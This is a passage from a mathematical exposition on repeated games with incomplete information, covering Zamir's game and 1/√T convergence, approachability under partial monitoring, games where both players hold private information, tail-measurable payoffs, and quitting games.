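which is of order (ln T)/T. After 10,000 stages this is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 from the general bound.

### Where the square root comes from

For the excess to be of order 1/√T, revealing information must cost player 1 little at later stages. Zamir found such a game in 1972, and Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, gives its tables:

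| Zamir's game | Left, a | Right, a | Left, b | Right, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

In every average table the bottom row is the negative of the top row, and player 2 has a mixture of columns that makes the expected payoff zero in both rows. So u is zero everywhere, and in the long run player 2 loses nothing by not knowing the state. In a finite game, player 1 can still profit from player 2's ignorance.

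The dual recursion solves this game exactly. Top costs player 2 one unit more in state a than in state b, whichever column player 2 plays, and Bottom costs one unit less. Let D be the difference between the total charges still outstanding in state a and in state b. It falls by 1 after Top and rises by 1 after Bottom, and player 2 cannot influence it. Player 2's column affects only the average of the two costs, and the best choice makes player 1 indifferent between the rows. The value is then the same as if a fair coin chose every row, which leads to

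T w_T(x) = (1/2) E|D + S_T| − T (x_a + x_b)/2,

where S_T is the sum of T independent steps, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Minimising w_T(x) + x·p at the even prior gives D = 0 and

v_T(1/2) = E|S_T| / (2T).

The value is 1/2 for one stage, 1/4 for two and about 0.040 for a hundred. By the central limit theorem, S_T/√T is approximately normal for large T, so the value is about 0.399/√T, where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal density at its centre. For another prior p, the same calculation replaces 0.399 with the height of the density at its p-quantile, the point with probability p to its left. At p = 0.1 the value is about 0.175/√T.

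Player 2's optimal strategy at the even prior needs only a count. Let D now be the number of Bottoms minus the number of Tops so far, and let S be the sum of one random step for each stage after the current one. Player 2 plays Left with probability

3/8 + (1/8) · [ P(D + S > 0) − P(D + S < 0) ].

In a two-stage game, this is 3/8 in the first stage and, in the second, 1/4 after Top or 1/2 after Bottom. The total loss is at most 1/2 in each state, which matches the game's value of 1/4 per stage.

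The normal density appeared in this theory before anyone had a probabilistic explanation for it. De Meyer (1993) recounts in *Repeated Games and the Central Limit Theorem* that Mertens and Zamir showed that, in a particular two-state game, √T times the excess tends to a limit related to the density. Mertens and Zamir (1977) also isolated the underlying fact about beliefs in *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale*. Among all sequences of probabilities that start at p and whose expected next value always equals the current one, the largest expected total movement over T steps, divided by √T, tends to the normal density at its p-quantile. At p = 1/2 this limit is 0.399, compared with 0.5 from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument.

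Mertens and Zamir's proof obtained the density by solving a differential equation. De Meyer first extended that method to a wider class of games, then derived the density from the central limit theorem. *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (Sandomirskiy, 2012) describes how the proof for belief movements rewrites the total movement in terms of the final distribution of an auxiliary random process, to which a central limit theorem applies. In Zamir's game, this process is the coin-tossing walk. *The Maximal Variation of a Bounded Martingale and the Central Limit Theorem* (De Meyer, 1998) extends the result to other measures of movement.

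Mertens and Zamir showed that in games with two states, two rows and two columns, the excess is at most of order T^(−2/3), except in a class of games where u is zero everywhere. The excess in the diagonal game is well within that bound.

### The number of states

With many equally likely states, the sum of square roots in the general bound equals √(|K| − 1). Neyman measures the prior's uncertainty by its entropy H(p) instead and proves that the excess is at most

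M √(2H(p)/T) ≤ M √(2 ln|K| / T).

For two equally likely states, the old factor is slightly better, at 1 against 1.18 for the new one. For 100 states the old factor is about 9.9 and the new one about 3.0, and for 10,000 they are about 100 and 4.3. The new bound depends on entropy in the same way as the bound for multiplicative weights started at the prior, although Neyman's proof uses the beliefs.

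Neyman also shows that one cannot improve the order √(ln|K|/T) in general. The proof combines n independent copies of Zamir's game, which gives 2^n states. At each stage player 1 chooses which copy counts. By spending T/n stages on each copy, player 1 earns the excess from a game of T/n stages n times, so the average excess per stage is of order √(n/T).

Sandomirskiy shows that with infinitely many states, convergence can be slower than 1/√T if the prior spreads enough probability over very unlikely states. The examples also need infinitely many actions, because Neyman announced a bound that keeps the excess at order 1/√T for any number of states when both players have finitely many actions.

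### Recovering cav u from the charges

De Meyer and Rosenberg (1997), in *"Cav u" and the dual game*, used duality to give another proof that v_T tends to cav u. They work with the charges because one stage changes them only by a step of order 1/T, from x to x + (x − g(i, y))/T, while a single row can move a belief from 1/2 to 1.

The proof looks for a function that nearly satisfies the dual recursion when T is large. The candidate is

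w(x) = max over q of [ u(q) − q·x ].

Suppose q attains this maximum and w is smooth near x. A small change h in the charges then changes w by about −q·h, so the right-hand side of the recursion is approximately

T w(x) − q·x + min over y of max over i of q·g(i, y).

The last term is u(q), the value of the average game. Since u(q) − q·x = w(x), the total is (T + 1) w(x), as the recursion requires. Converting w back by the conjugacy formula gives cav u, the smallest concave function above u. The proof must also deal with the points where w has a kink and the approximation is poor.

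Laraki (2002), in *Repeated games with lack of information on one side*, handles those points with a game in continuous time. A point in the space of cost vectors starts at −x and moves for one unit of time with velocity g(x̂, y), where x̂ and y are the players' current mixed actions. At the end, player 1 receives the point's largest coordinate. Dividing the time into T equal steps gives the T-stage dual game.

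The value φ(t, ζ) of the continuous game, from position ζ at time t, solves

∂φ/∂t + u(∇φ) = 0, with φ(1, ζ) = max over k of ζ_k,

where ∇φ is the vector of slopes of φ in ζ. A smooth solution may not exist, so Laraki uses viscosity solutions, a standard notion of solution that allows kinks, and shows that there is exactly one. It is

φ(t, ζ) = max over q of [ q·ζ + (1 − t) u(q) ],

which equals w(x) at time 0 and position −x. The point moves by the same rule as in Vieille's proof about weak approachability, where the players also know how long the game will last.

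## When the opponent's actions are not observed

All of player 2's strategies so far use player 1's rows to update tallies, promises or charges. But player 2 may see only some effect of what player 1 did. For example, a trader may see the price move without knowing who placed which order.

Suppose that after each stage player 2 receives a signal from a finite list. In state k, when player 1 plays row i and player 2 plays column j, signal s appears with probability H^k(s | i, j). Both players know these probabilities. Player 2 remembers past columns and signals but sees neither the rows nor the costs, while player 1 still sees everything.

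### Flags and non-revealing play

If player 1 plays the mixed row x in state k, each column that player 2 might choose gives a distribution of signals. The flag of x in state k is the list of these distributions, one per column. At each stage, player 2 sees only one random signal, drawn from the flag's distribution for the column just played. Player 2 cannot distinguish two mixed rows with the same flag, so the flag is the most that player 2 can learn about player 1's mixture. If player 2 sees the rows, the flag is equivalent to the mixed row. If player 2 sees nothing, which is called playing in the dark, there is only one flag.

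Player 1 can now use a different mixed row x^k in each state k and still reveal nothing, as long as the rows for states with positive probability q_k all have the same flag. The non-revealing value u(q) becomes the value of the one-stage game in which player 1 chooses such a collection of rows and the payoff is Σ_k q_k G^k(x^k, y). If no such collection exists, u(q) is −∞. With this u, Aumann and Maschler's theorem still holds, and the long-run value is cav u(p).

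The diagonal game shows how much the signals matter.

| What player 2 sees | Player 1 reveals nothing by playing | u(q) | Long-run value at an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row | The same mixed row in both states | q(1 − q) | 1/4 |
| The row, misreported one time in four | The same mixed row in both states | q(1 − q) | 1/4 |
| The row, but only after paying 1 to look | The same mixed row in both states | q(1 − q) | 1/4 |
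| Nothing | Any pair of mixed rows | min(q, 1 − q) | 1/2 |
| Whether the row fits the state | Top in a as often as Bottom in b | min(q, 1 − q) | 1/2 |
| The payment | Bottom in a and Top in b | 0 | 0 |

Noise does not hurt player 2 in the long run. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, the noisy report is "Top" with probability 1/4 + x/2, so different mixtures still have different flags. In the third case, player 2 has an extra column that reveals the row but gives a loss of 1 in both states, while Left and Right reveal nothing. The flag again determines the mixed row, and player 2 can learn it by playing the extra column in a share of the stages that tends to zero.

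If player 2 gets no signal about player 1's actions, player 1 can play Top forever in state a and Bottom forever in state b, and player 2 can do no better than play a fixed mixture of columns. The same happens if player 2 learns only whether the row matches the state (Top in a, Bottom in b). Anyone who knew the state could infer the row from this signal, but player 2 sees the same signal every time because player 1 always plays the matching row.

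Player 2 does better seeing the payments than seeing the rows. A payment of 1 on Left occurs only in state a, and a payment of 1 on Right only in state b. Player 2 can therefore play either column until the first payment of 1, then switch to the other column forever, paying at most 1 in total however long the game lasts.

### When the half-space test fails

When player 2 observes the rows, player 2 can approach a closed convex set if every half-space containing it is approachable. Mannor and colleagues use the mismatch game to show that this condition is not sufficient when signals are poor. They treat the game as a Blackwell vector game, in which player 1 plays a single sequence of rows for both coordinates. The average vector is again (r − s, s − r), where r is the fraction of stages in which player 1 plays Bottom and s is the fraction in which player 2 plays Right. If the rows are visible,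 player 2 can bring this average to the non-positive quadrant by counting how often player 1 plays Bottom.

When player 2 does not observe player 1's actions, the expected share of the T stages in which player 2 plays Right does not depend on what player 1 does, so player 1 can calculate it from player 2's strategy. If this share is at most 1/2, player 1 plays Bottom throughout and the expected first coordinate is at least 1/2. Otherwise player 1 plays Top throughout and the expected second coordinate is above 1/2. Player 2 therefore cannot approach the quadrant.

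Player 2 can still approach every half-space that contains the target set. For non-negative weights w_a and w_b, the weighted sum of the coordinates is (w_a − w_b)(r − s). Player 2 keeps this sum at or below zero by playing Right forever if w_a ≥ w_b, and Left forever otherwise. Mannor and colleagues show that signals never matter for a half-space, because if player 2 can approach it at all, a single mixed column keeps the expected payoff inside it against every row. So player 2 needs to observe player 1 only when there are several criteria to balance.

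Player 1 cannot exclude the quadrant either. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet 2018, first appeared in 2011) proves this with a strategy that alternates between long blocks of Left and long blocks of Right. Each stage adds 0 or 1 to the running total of r − s in a Left block, and 0 or −1 in a Right block. If every block is much longer than all the earlier ones together, the average of r − s is at least about zero at the end of each Left block and at most about zero at the end of each Right block. The average therefore passes close to zero between these points infinitely often, although player 2 does not know when.

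Even if both players know the length of the game, player 1 cannot keep the average away from the quadrant. Player 2 can play Left for the first half, guess player 1's share of Bottom in that half, and play Right in the second half with probability equal to the guess. If the guess is right, r − s over the whole game is about half of player 1's share of Bottom in the second half, so it lies between 0 and 1/2. If player 2 divides the game into m equal parts and guesses correctly after each, r − s ends between 0 and about 1/m. The chance of guessing correctly to a given precision is small, but it does not shrink as the game gets longer. Vieille's either-or result for games of known length therefore also fails, even for a convex target.

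### Why Kohlberg's strategy still works

Player 2's problem in the repeated game is easier to analyse, because player 1 can choose a separate mixed row for each state. Suppose player 2 plays y and the flag is h. The costs compatible with h in state k form an interval, which runs over all mixed rows with flag h in that state. Since player 1's choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another, the compatible cost vectors form a box, with one interval per state. Let R(y, h) be the corner of the box where every cost is highest:

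R_k(y, h) = max { G^k(x, y) : x has flag h in state k }.

This corner is in the box, so player 1 has a non-revealing plan that produces it. Mannor and colleagues call this the upper-right-corner property and show that Kohlberg implicitly relied on it.

The vector version of the mismatch game lacks this property. If player 2 plays Right with probability y without observing player 1's actions, the compatible vectors form a segment from (−y, y) to (1 − y, −(1 − y)). Taking the worst value of each coordinate gives the corner (1 − y, y), which is not on the segment because no single row is worst for both coordinates. In the repeated game with the same two tables, however, player 1 can reach the corner by playing Bottom in state a and Top in state b. The non-revealing value is then min(q, 1 − q) instead of zero, so the half-space test correctly rejects the guarantee (0, 0).

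For the proof, assume that every state can produce the same flags and, for the moment, that player 2 sees the flag after each stage. Let l satisfy l·q ≥ u(q) for every q, with the new u. Player 2 then follows the excess-weight rule, but plays a mixed column y that is optimal in the non-revealing game at the weights q rather than in G(q), and enters the corner R(y, h) in the tallies in place of the unknown costs.

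Whatever flag h follows, the corner comes from a non-revealing plan, so

Σ_k q_k R_k(y, h) ≤ u(q) ≤ l·q.

This is the nearest-point condition for the sequence of corners, so by Blackwell's argument their average is within 2M/√T of the orthant of l, where M bounds the length of the vectors that player 1's non-revealing plans can produce. In the true state, the expected cost at each stage is at most the corner's coordinate, so the same bound holds for the average cost.

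The argument does not require player 1 to play a non-revealing plan. The tally for the true state is safe because it allows for the worst row that fits the flag, and the other tallies are hypothetical. In the dark diagonal game, let y be the probability that player 2 plays Left. At every stage, player 2 enters y in the tally for state a and 1 − y in the tally for state b. With l = (1/2, 1/2), the rule reduces to balancing Left and Right.

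### Estimating a flag

Player 2 sees signals, not flags, and only for the columns it plays. The standard remedy is for player 2 to divide the game into blocks of L stages and use one mixed column throughout each block. With probability 1 − γ it follows the rule above, and with probability γ it explores by picking a column uniformly at random. Every column then has some chance of being played at every stage, and player 1 cannot predict when player 2 will explore.

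At the end of the block, player 2 estimates how often each column j produces each signal s. Every stage in which j was played and s was observed counts as 1 divided by the probability of playing j, and player 2 divides the total by L. If j had probability 0.05, each such stage counts 20 times. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, even if player 1 changed rows during the block. Player 2 then replaces the estimated list with the nearest feasible flag and treats the whole block as one stage.

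Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011), in *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*, work out the errors for this type of strategy. Exploration adds an error of order γ. The estimated flag is off by about 1/√(γL), and Blackwell's strategy over T/L blocks leaves a distance of order √(L/T). All three are of order T^(−1/5) when

L = T^(3/5) and γ = T^(−1/5).

A game of 100,000 stages is then divided into 100 blocks of 1,000 stages each, and the player explores in a tenth of the stages. The error is of order 0.1, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. If the player observed the rows, it would be of order 0.003.

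Mannor and colleagues also give a version that does not require player 2 to know T. Block n has about n^(3/2) stages and an exploration rate of n^(−1/2). Player 2 gives later blocks more weight in the average because they are longer, and the error is still of order T^(−1/5).

### Perchet's condition for convex sets

Perchet showed that in a vector game with signals, player 2 can approach a closed convex target C if and only if, for every flag h, some mixed column y keeps every vector compatible with y and h in C. When player 2 sees the rows, only one vector is compatible with each pair, and the condition is Blackwell's reply condition. In the dark mismatch game, the condition fails because no y puts the whole segment of compatible vectors in the target quadrant.

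To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails at a flag h. For every y, player 1 then has a mixed row x(y) with flag h that puts the expected vector at least a fixed distance δ from C. All mixed rows with flag h give player 2 the same distribution of signals, so player 2's expected average column over T stages, ȳ, is the same whichever of them player 1 uses. Player 1 can therefore compute ȳ in advance and play x(ȳ) at every stage, which keeps the expected distance from C at δ or more. Since x(ȳ) depends on T and on player 2's strategy, this does not show that player 1 can exclude C.

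For the other direction, Perchet has player 2 choose from a finite list of mixed columns and group the stages by the column used. A no-regret method ensures that each column is nearly the best reply to the average flag in its group, unless the group contains a negligible share of the stages. By the condition, the average vector in every substantial group is close to C. Since C is convex and the overall average is a weighted mean of these group averages, the overall average is also close to C.

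Perchet also uses the condition to derive player 2's half of the cav u theorem. If, for some flag, player 2 had no column that kept the whole box within l, a hyperplane would separate the possible corners from the orthant. The hyperplane's weights would form a vector q with u(q) > l·q, which contradicts the choice of l.

The corner can also repair the half-space test in vector games that lack the upper-right-corner property. Mannor and colleagues prove that player 2 can approach an orthant exactly when every half-space containing it passes the test with corners replacing the original payoffs. In the dark mismatch game the corners are (1 − y, y), whose coordinates add up to 1. The half-space where the coordinates add up to at most zero therefore fails the test, which correctly shows that player 2 cannot approach the orthant.

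A polytope, a set bounded by finitely many flat faces, reduces to the same case. Player 2 uses one coordinate per face to record how far the payoff lies beyond it. For example, if the payoff is the single number r − s and the target is zero, the coordinates are r − s and s − r, which gives the mismatch game again. A general convex set may need infinitely many faces, and Mannor and colleagues extend the test to that case only in an infinite-dimensional space.

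### Faster strategies

Perchet's strategy slows down because it needs an ever finer list of mixed columns. The work per stage keeps growing, and the convergence rate worsens with the number of columns. *Set-Valued Approachability and Online Learning with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) avoids this by treating each stage's payoff as the whole set of compatible vectors.

This set does not depend linearly on player 2's mixture. Suppose two rows produce the same signal, with payoffs 1 and −1 if player 2 plays Left, and −1 and 1 if player 2 plays Right. If player 2 plays Right with probability y, the compatible payoffs run from −|1 − 2y| to |1 − 2y|. As y increases, this interval shrinks to the single point 0 at y = 1/2 and then widens again. Mannor and colleagues handle this difficulty by adding a third column, in which player 2 plays Left and Right with equal probability.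 Any mixture is a weighted average of this column and either Left or Right, and the interval changes linearly with the weights.

Player 2 then tracks how often each extended column occurs together with each of finitely many basic flags. Using Blackwell's ordinary strategy, Player 2 can approach the set of joint frequencies for which all compatible payoffs lie in C. For polytopes, the computation per stage is constant and the convergence rate is T^(−1/5) in any dimension. The method is still inefficient for other convex sets.

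*Online learning and Blackwell approachability with partial monitoring* (Kwon and Perchet, 2017) improves the rate for polytopes to T^(−1/3) by dropping the blocks. Player 2 makes a new estimate of the flag at every stage. Each estimate is very noisy, but it enters the tallies linearly, so the noise averages out over the whole game instead of within one block. With an exploration rate of T^(−1/3), the loss from exploring and the remaining noise are both of order T^(−1/3).

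If the distribution of signals does not depend on player 2's column, as with the misreported row in the diagonal game, player 2 does not have to explore. Kwon and Perchet then achieve a rate of T^(−1/2), the same order as with observed rows. The last column below gives the number of stages at which each rate reaches 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Strategy | Order of the error | Stages to reach 0.1 |
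|---|---|---|
| Perchet, with three columns | T^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 |
| Mannor and colleagues | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 |
| Kwon and Perchet, any signals | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| Kwon and Perchet, signals independent of the column | T^(−1/2) | 100 |

No strategy can improve on the orders T^(−1/3) and T^(−1/2) for these two classes of signals in general. For T^(−1/3), Kwon and Perchet use a known lower bound for a guessing game in which the player must match the opponent's action. The player sees that action only by choosing a third option, which always gives a loss of 1. Choosing it in a share γ of the stages adds about γ to the average loss and leaves an error of about 1/√(γT). These two terms balance when γ is about T^(−1/3), so both are again of order T^(−1/3).

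However, the constants can be large. Kwon and Perchet's leading term is 16 M^(1/3) B^(2/3) / T^(1/3), where M bounds the length of the payoff vectors and B grows with the number of columns and linear pieces. With M = 1 and B = 6, the bound falls below 1 only after about 150,000 stages. Mannor and colleagues show how to rewrite player 2's problem in the repeated game as a vector game with signals, so the rates also apply to that problem if every state can produce the same flags.

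Perchet and Quincampoix (2018), in *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals*, give the first necessary and sufficient condition for approaching targets that are not convex. They replace the unknown payoff with the most that player 2 could know, which is the pair of player 2's own mixture and the flag, and study the long-run distribution of these pairs. The target becomes the set of distributions whose compatible payoffs all lie in the original target. They then adapt the nearest-point condition to this space, using a distance that measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The condition is general, but it does not provide a practical strategy for an arbitrary target.

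### Signals that depend on the state

Kohlberg's proof is more complicated when some flags are possible only in certain states. If player 1 produces such a flag, player 2 learns that the true state belongs to a smaller set and has to adapt. In the diagonal game with visible payments, the only flag possible in both states is the one where player 1 is never paid, so any other flag rules out a state.

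Perchet handles this by having player 2 enter −A in the tally of any state that could not have produced the stage's flag, where A is the largest absolute cost in the tables. Since −A is no higher than any cost that could occur, the excess-weight rule soon stops protecting a state that player 1 has ruled out. The true state can always produce its own flags, so its tally is never too low. Player 2 therefore keeps the vector l chosen at the start and needs no new prior for the smaller set.

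In the three-column game, where a single visible payment identifies the state, no plan is non-revealing when both states are possible, so u(q) = −∞ for 0 < q < 1. Since both tables have value 0, cav u is 0 everywhere.

Random rewards usually don't rule out any possibility with certainty, but they provide evidence that accumulates. For this case, Shimkin and Shwartz's *Asymptotically efficient adaptive strategies in repeated games. (2). Asymptotic optimality* establishes an asymptotic bound on what the uninformed player, who sees the opponent's actions, can achieve, and constructs strategies that attain it. The main issue is gathering statistical evidence efficiently when the opponent's choices affect both the evidence and the payoffs.

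A variant of the diagonal game shows how quickly such evidence can work. Let each payment be 1 or 0 at random, and suppose player 2 sees both the row and the payment. The probabilities of a payment of 1 are:

| | Left, state a | Right, state a | Left, state b | Right, state b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each table has value 0.24. Player 2's optimal mixed action plays Left with probability 0.4 in state a and 0.6 in state b. After each stage, player 2 can compare how likely the observed payments would be in each state, given the rows and columns played, and then use the optimal mixed action for the more likely state. Player 2 needs no assumption about player 1's strategy, because the comparison uses only the known payment probabilities.

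Whichever row player 1 picks, player 2 has at least a 40% chance of choosing the column where the payment is informative. The probability that player 2 favours the wrong state after t stages is therefore at most about 0.992^t. A mistake adds at most 0.12 to the expected payment in a stage, so the expected total excess over 0.24 per stage stays below 15 however long the game lasts, and the average excess over T stages is of order 1/T. Player 2 learns this quickly because both optimal columns keep producing evidence about the state. If the best column in one state gave the same payments in both, player 2 would occasionally have to play another column to check the state.

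## Where the guarantee fails or changes form

The results so far assume that player 2 has no private information, that costs are averaged over stages, that no action ends the game, and that the state never changes. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes what player 2 can guarantee.

### When player 2 also has private information

Suppose chance draws k with prior p and, independently, m with prior q. Player 1 learns only k, player 2 learns only m, and the pair (k, m) determines the table G^{k,m}. Let u(p, q) be the value of the average table, in which neither player uses private information.

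Each player can now gain by revealing something. For fixed q, let cav_I u be the smallest concave function of p that is nowhere below u. For fixed p, let vex_II u be the largest convex function of q that is nowhere above u. The order in which we apply the two operations matters:

- vex cav u means vex_II cav_I u, which concavifies in p first and then convexifies in q.
- cav vex u means cav_I vex_II u, which takes the same steps in the opposite order.

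Aumann and Maschler proved that the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 is vex cav u(p, q), and the highest that player 1 can guarantee is cav vex u(p, q). The second is never greater than the first, and Renault notes that the game has a uniform value exactly when they are equal.

The proof of player 2's half of the theorem uses only tools from earlier sections. If player 2 ignores m, the table for each k is effectively Σ_m q_m G^{k,m}, and Blackwell's strategy holds the expected cost to cav_I u(p, q). Player 2 can do better by first sending a message that splits q, as player 1 split the prior in the basic game, and then aiming at a guarantee vector chosen for the resulting belief about m. The best split lowers the expected cost to vex cav u(p, q). Player 2 therefore still uses guarantee vectors, but needs one for each message, and each vector bounds costs averaged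 over m.

Mertens and Zamir found a game in which the two numbers differ. Each component has two possible values. The game has four columns, and the table lists their payoffs from left to right.

| State | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| a, b′ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′, b | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′, b′ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b. In the average table, every entry of the top row is p − q or its negative, and every entry of the bottom row is 1 − p − q or its negative. The four columns contain all four combinations of signs, so player 2 can always find one that is bad for player 1 in both rows. Player 1 should therefore play the row with the smaller entries, which gives

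u(p, q) = −min( |p − q|, |1 − p − q| ).

Now let both priors be even. Every row of every table sums to zero, so player 2 can hold the payoff to 0 by choosing each column with probability 1/4 at every stage. This is vex cav u, and player 2 cannot guarantee less. If player 1 stays silent about k, player 2 can use m freely and bring the payoff down to −1/2. By partly revealing k, so that the belief about a moves to 1/4 or 3/4, player 1 can guarantee −1/4, but no more. This is cav vex u. Because the two guarantees differ, the game has no uniform value.

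Player 1 could secure 0 in the long run by knowing player 2's strategy, and player 2 could hold the payoff to −1/4 by knowing player 1's.

Each finite game still has a value v_T(p, q), and Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge. The limit f is the only continuous function that satisfies both of these equations:

f = vex_II max(u, f)

f = cav_I min(u, f).

Where f is above u, player 1 reveals information, because the second equation makes f an average, over some split of p, of its values at points where f is no higher than u. The first equation similarly implies that player 2 reveals information where f is below u. In the four-table game with p = 1/2, the solution is −q(1 − 2q) for q up to 1/4 and −1/8 for q between 1/4 and 3/4. So with even priors the values of the finite games tend to −1/8, halfway between the two guarantees.

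The block strategy that guaranteed the limit of the finite values in the basic game fails here, because once player 2's columns have revealed something about m, player 1 can use it in every later block. Player 2 can therefore hold the cost close to −1/8 in a long game of known length, but only to 0 if the length is unknown. According to Renault, the theorems on the guarantees and on the limit extend to games where the players' private information is correlated.

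### Payoffs that are not averages

A firm may care about whether its rate of research breakthroughs exceeds some threshold, rather than about its average result. Castellon Koltun and colleagues give this as an example of a tail-measurable payoff, which does not change when the players alter any finite number of moves. Long-run averages are tail-measurable, unlike discounted sums. As reported in the first section, the most player 1 can guarantee for every such payoff is still the concavification of the non-revealing value. But player 2 may have no strategy that holds player 1's payoff to this amount.

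In a counterexample, the players alternate moves, and each chooses Left or Right on every turn. The cost depends only on which players choose Left infinitely often.

| What happens in the long run | Cost in state a | Cost in state b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays Left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only player 1 plays Left infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 ignores the state, which is a with probability p. Player 2 can enforce the first row of the table, at an expected cost of 2 − 3p, or leave player 1 to choose between the second row, worth 1 − 3p, and the third, worth 0. Hence

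u(p) = min( 2 − 3p, max(0, 1 − 3p) ).

This function falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/3, stays there until p = 2/3 and then falls to −1. The smallest concave function above it, cav u, is a straight line from p = 0 to p = 2/3, so cav u(1/2) = 1/4. Player 1 can guarantee this amount by playing Right forever in state a and, in state b, tossing a fair coin once to choose between Left forever and Right forever. If player 1 plays Left, player 2 learns that the state is b, and player 1 earns at least 1. If player 1 plays Right, player 2's belief in a rises to 2/3, and the expected payoff is 0 whatever player 2 does.

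Now fix any strategy of player 2. Player 1 can work out how player 2 would behave against an opponent who always plays Right. Let e be the probability that player 2 would then play Left infinitely often. After enough turns, the history so far shows almost certainly which way player 2's play will go. Player 1 therefore plays as follows:

- In state a, play Right forever. The expected payoff is −e.
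- In state b, play Right until player 2's long-run behaviour is almost certain. If player 2 is going to keep playing Left, continue with Right and collect 2. Otherwise switch to Left forever and collect at least 1. The expected payoff is at least 2e + (1 − e) = 1 + e.

With an even prior, player 1 can keep the average at or above 1/2, up to an arbitrarily small error. Player 2 can hold it to exactly 1/2 by playing Right forever, which gives the guarantee (0, 1), or by playing Left forever, which gives (−1, 2).

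The test for guarantees also fails. The vector (−1/2, 1) satisfies l·q ≥ u(q) for every q and has an expected loss of 1/4, but player 2 cannot guarantee it. Player 2 cannot tell when player 1 has finished revealing information without knowing player 1's strategy, and player 1 can wait for player 2 to settle.

The phrase "infinitely often" allows very rare moves to decide the cost, but this does not explain the gap between the players' guarantees. Castellon Koltun and colleagues show this with a second version, in which a player must choose Left in more than 10% of turns for it to count. Changing a negligible share of the moves then makes no difference to the cost, but player 1 can still guarantee only 1/4 and player 2 still cannot guarantee less than 1/2.

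### Actions that end the game

Blackwell's strategy relies on later stages to correct earlier ones. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (Flesch, Laraki and Perchet, 2016) studies games with quitting actions. The first time either player uses one, play stops and the payoff of that stage repeats forever. If only one player can quit, the game is called a Big Match, after an example Gillette introduced in 1957.

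One of their examples has a single payoff, which the approaching player wants to keep at 0. It becomes a two-state problem for player 2 if the cost in state b is the negative of the cost in state a. Only player 2 can quit.

| Big Match | Quit, a | Stay, a | Quit, b | Stay, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 knew that the next row would be Top with probability x, they could make the expected cost 0 in both states by quitting with probability 1 − x. The reply condition therefore holds for the guarantee (0, 0), and player 2 could achieve that guarantee if quitting did not end the game.

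Suppose player 2 could hold (0, 0) in the actual game. In state b, player 1 tosses a fair coin between the rows at every stage. Player 2 then loses an average of 1/2 per stage while staying and −1/2 per stage after quitting. To keep the average loss near 0, player 2 must have quit by some late stage N with probability at least about 1/2. In state a, player 1 tosses the same coin until stage N, so player 2 is just as likely to have quit. Player 1 then plays Top forever. The quits before N fix an average loss of 1/2 per stage, and player 2's loss after N is at least 0 whatever player 2 does. The long-run average loss in state a is therefore at least about 1/4.

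Player 2 cannot correct this excess, because it comes from plays of the game that are already over. By the same calculation, player 2 cannot hold the losses in both states below 1/6. Player 2 can hold them to 1/2 by quitting at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise staying forever.

Player 2 can do much better if the length of the game is known. With n stages left, including the present one, a quit fixes the cost of all n stages, while staying affects only one. If player 2 expects Top with probability x, the two effects cancel when player 2 quits with probability

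(1 − x) / (xn + 1 − x).

Against a fair coin with 100 stages left, this is 1/101. Player 2 does not know x but can use calibrated forecasts of the rows instead. Flesch and colleagues prove that such a strategy brings the expected average as close to the target as desired, provided the game is long enough and its length is known.

For a general convex target C, they give three conditions. Besides a mixed row x and a mixed column y, the conditions involve non-negative weights α on the rows and β on the columns, with totals of any size. One can think of these weights as quitting probabilities that are tiny at each stage but add up over a long game. Let p*(x, y) be the probability that at least one player quits, and let g*(x, y) be the part of the expected payoff that comes from those cases. The same formulas apply when weights replace a mixed action. The long-run payoff is then

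z = ( g(x, y) + g*(x, β) + g*(α, y) ) / ( 1 + p*(x, β) + p*(α, y) ).

Each condition requires that player 2 can bring z arbitrarily close to C. The conditions differ only in the order in which the players choose.

| Condition | Order of choices | Consequence when the length is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 picks x, player 2 picks y and β, player 1 picks α | If it holds, player 2 can approach C |
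| 2 | Player 1 picks x, player 2 picks y, player 1 picks α, player 2 picks β | Neither necessary nor sufficient |
| 3 | Player 1 picks x and α, player 2 picks y and β | If it fails, player 1 can exclude C |

The first condition is the hardest to satisfy because player 2 must commit before seeing α. Some convex targets fall between the first and third conditions, and for some of these neither player can succeed. If every action ends the game, there is only one stage, and Blackwell's either-or result fails for the same reason as in the one-stage games discussed earlier.

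If only player 2 can quit, all three conditions reduce to Blackwell's reply condition. For known lengths, every convex target is then either approachable by player 2 or excludable by player 1. If only player 1 can quit, the first two conditions coincide. For every mixture x of non-quitting rows, they require a mixed column y that puts g(x, y) in C and keeps the payoff in C if player 1 quits at that moment. This is necessary and sufficient for player 2 to approach C without knowing the length. In effect, player 2 plays Blackwell's game using only mixed columns that are safe against a quit.

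When the length of the game is known, player 2 can sometimes manage without such columns. In another of their examples, Left gives 1 whatever player 1 does, while Right gives 0 if player 1 quits and −1 if player 1 continues. The target average is again 0. Only Right is safe against a quit, but always playing it gives −1 per stage if player 1 never quits. In a game of T stages, player 2 can instead play Left with probability t/T at stage t. If player 1 quits after a share s of the stages, the earlier stages contribute s² − s to the expected average and the remaining ones contribute s(1 − s), up to an error of order 1/T. The total is therefore 0 up to that error, as it is if player 1 never quits.

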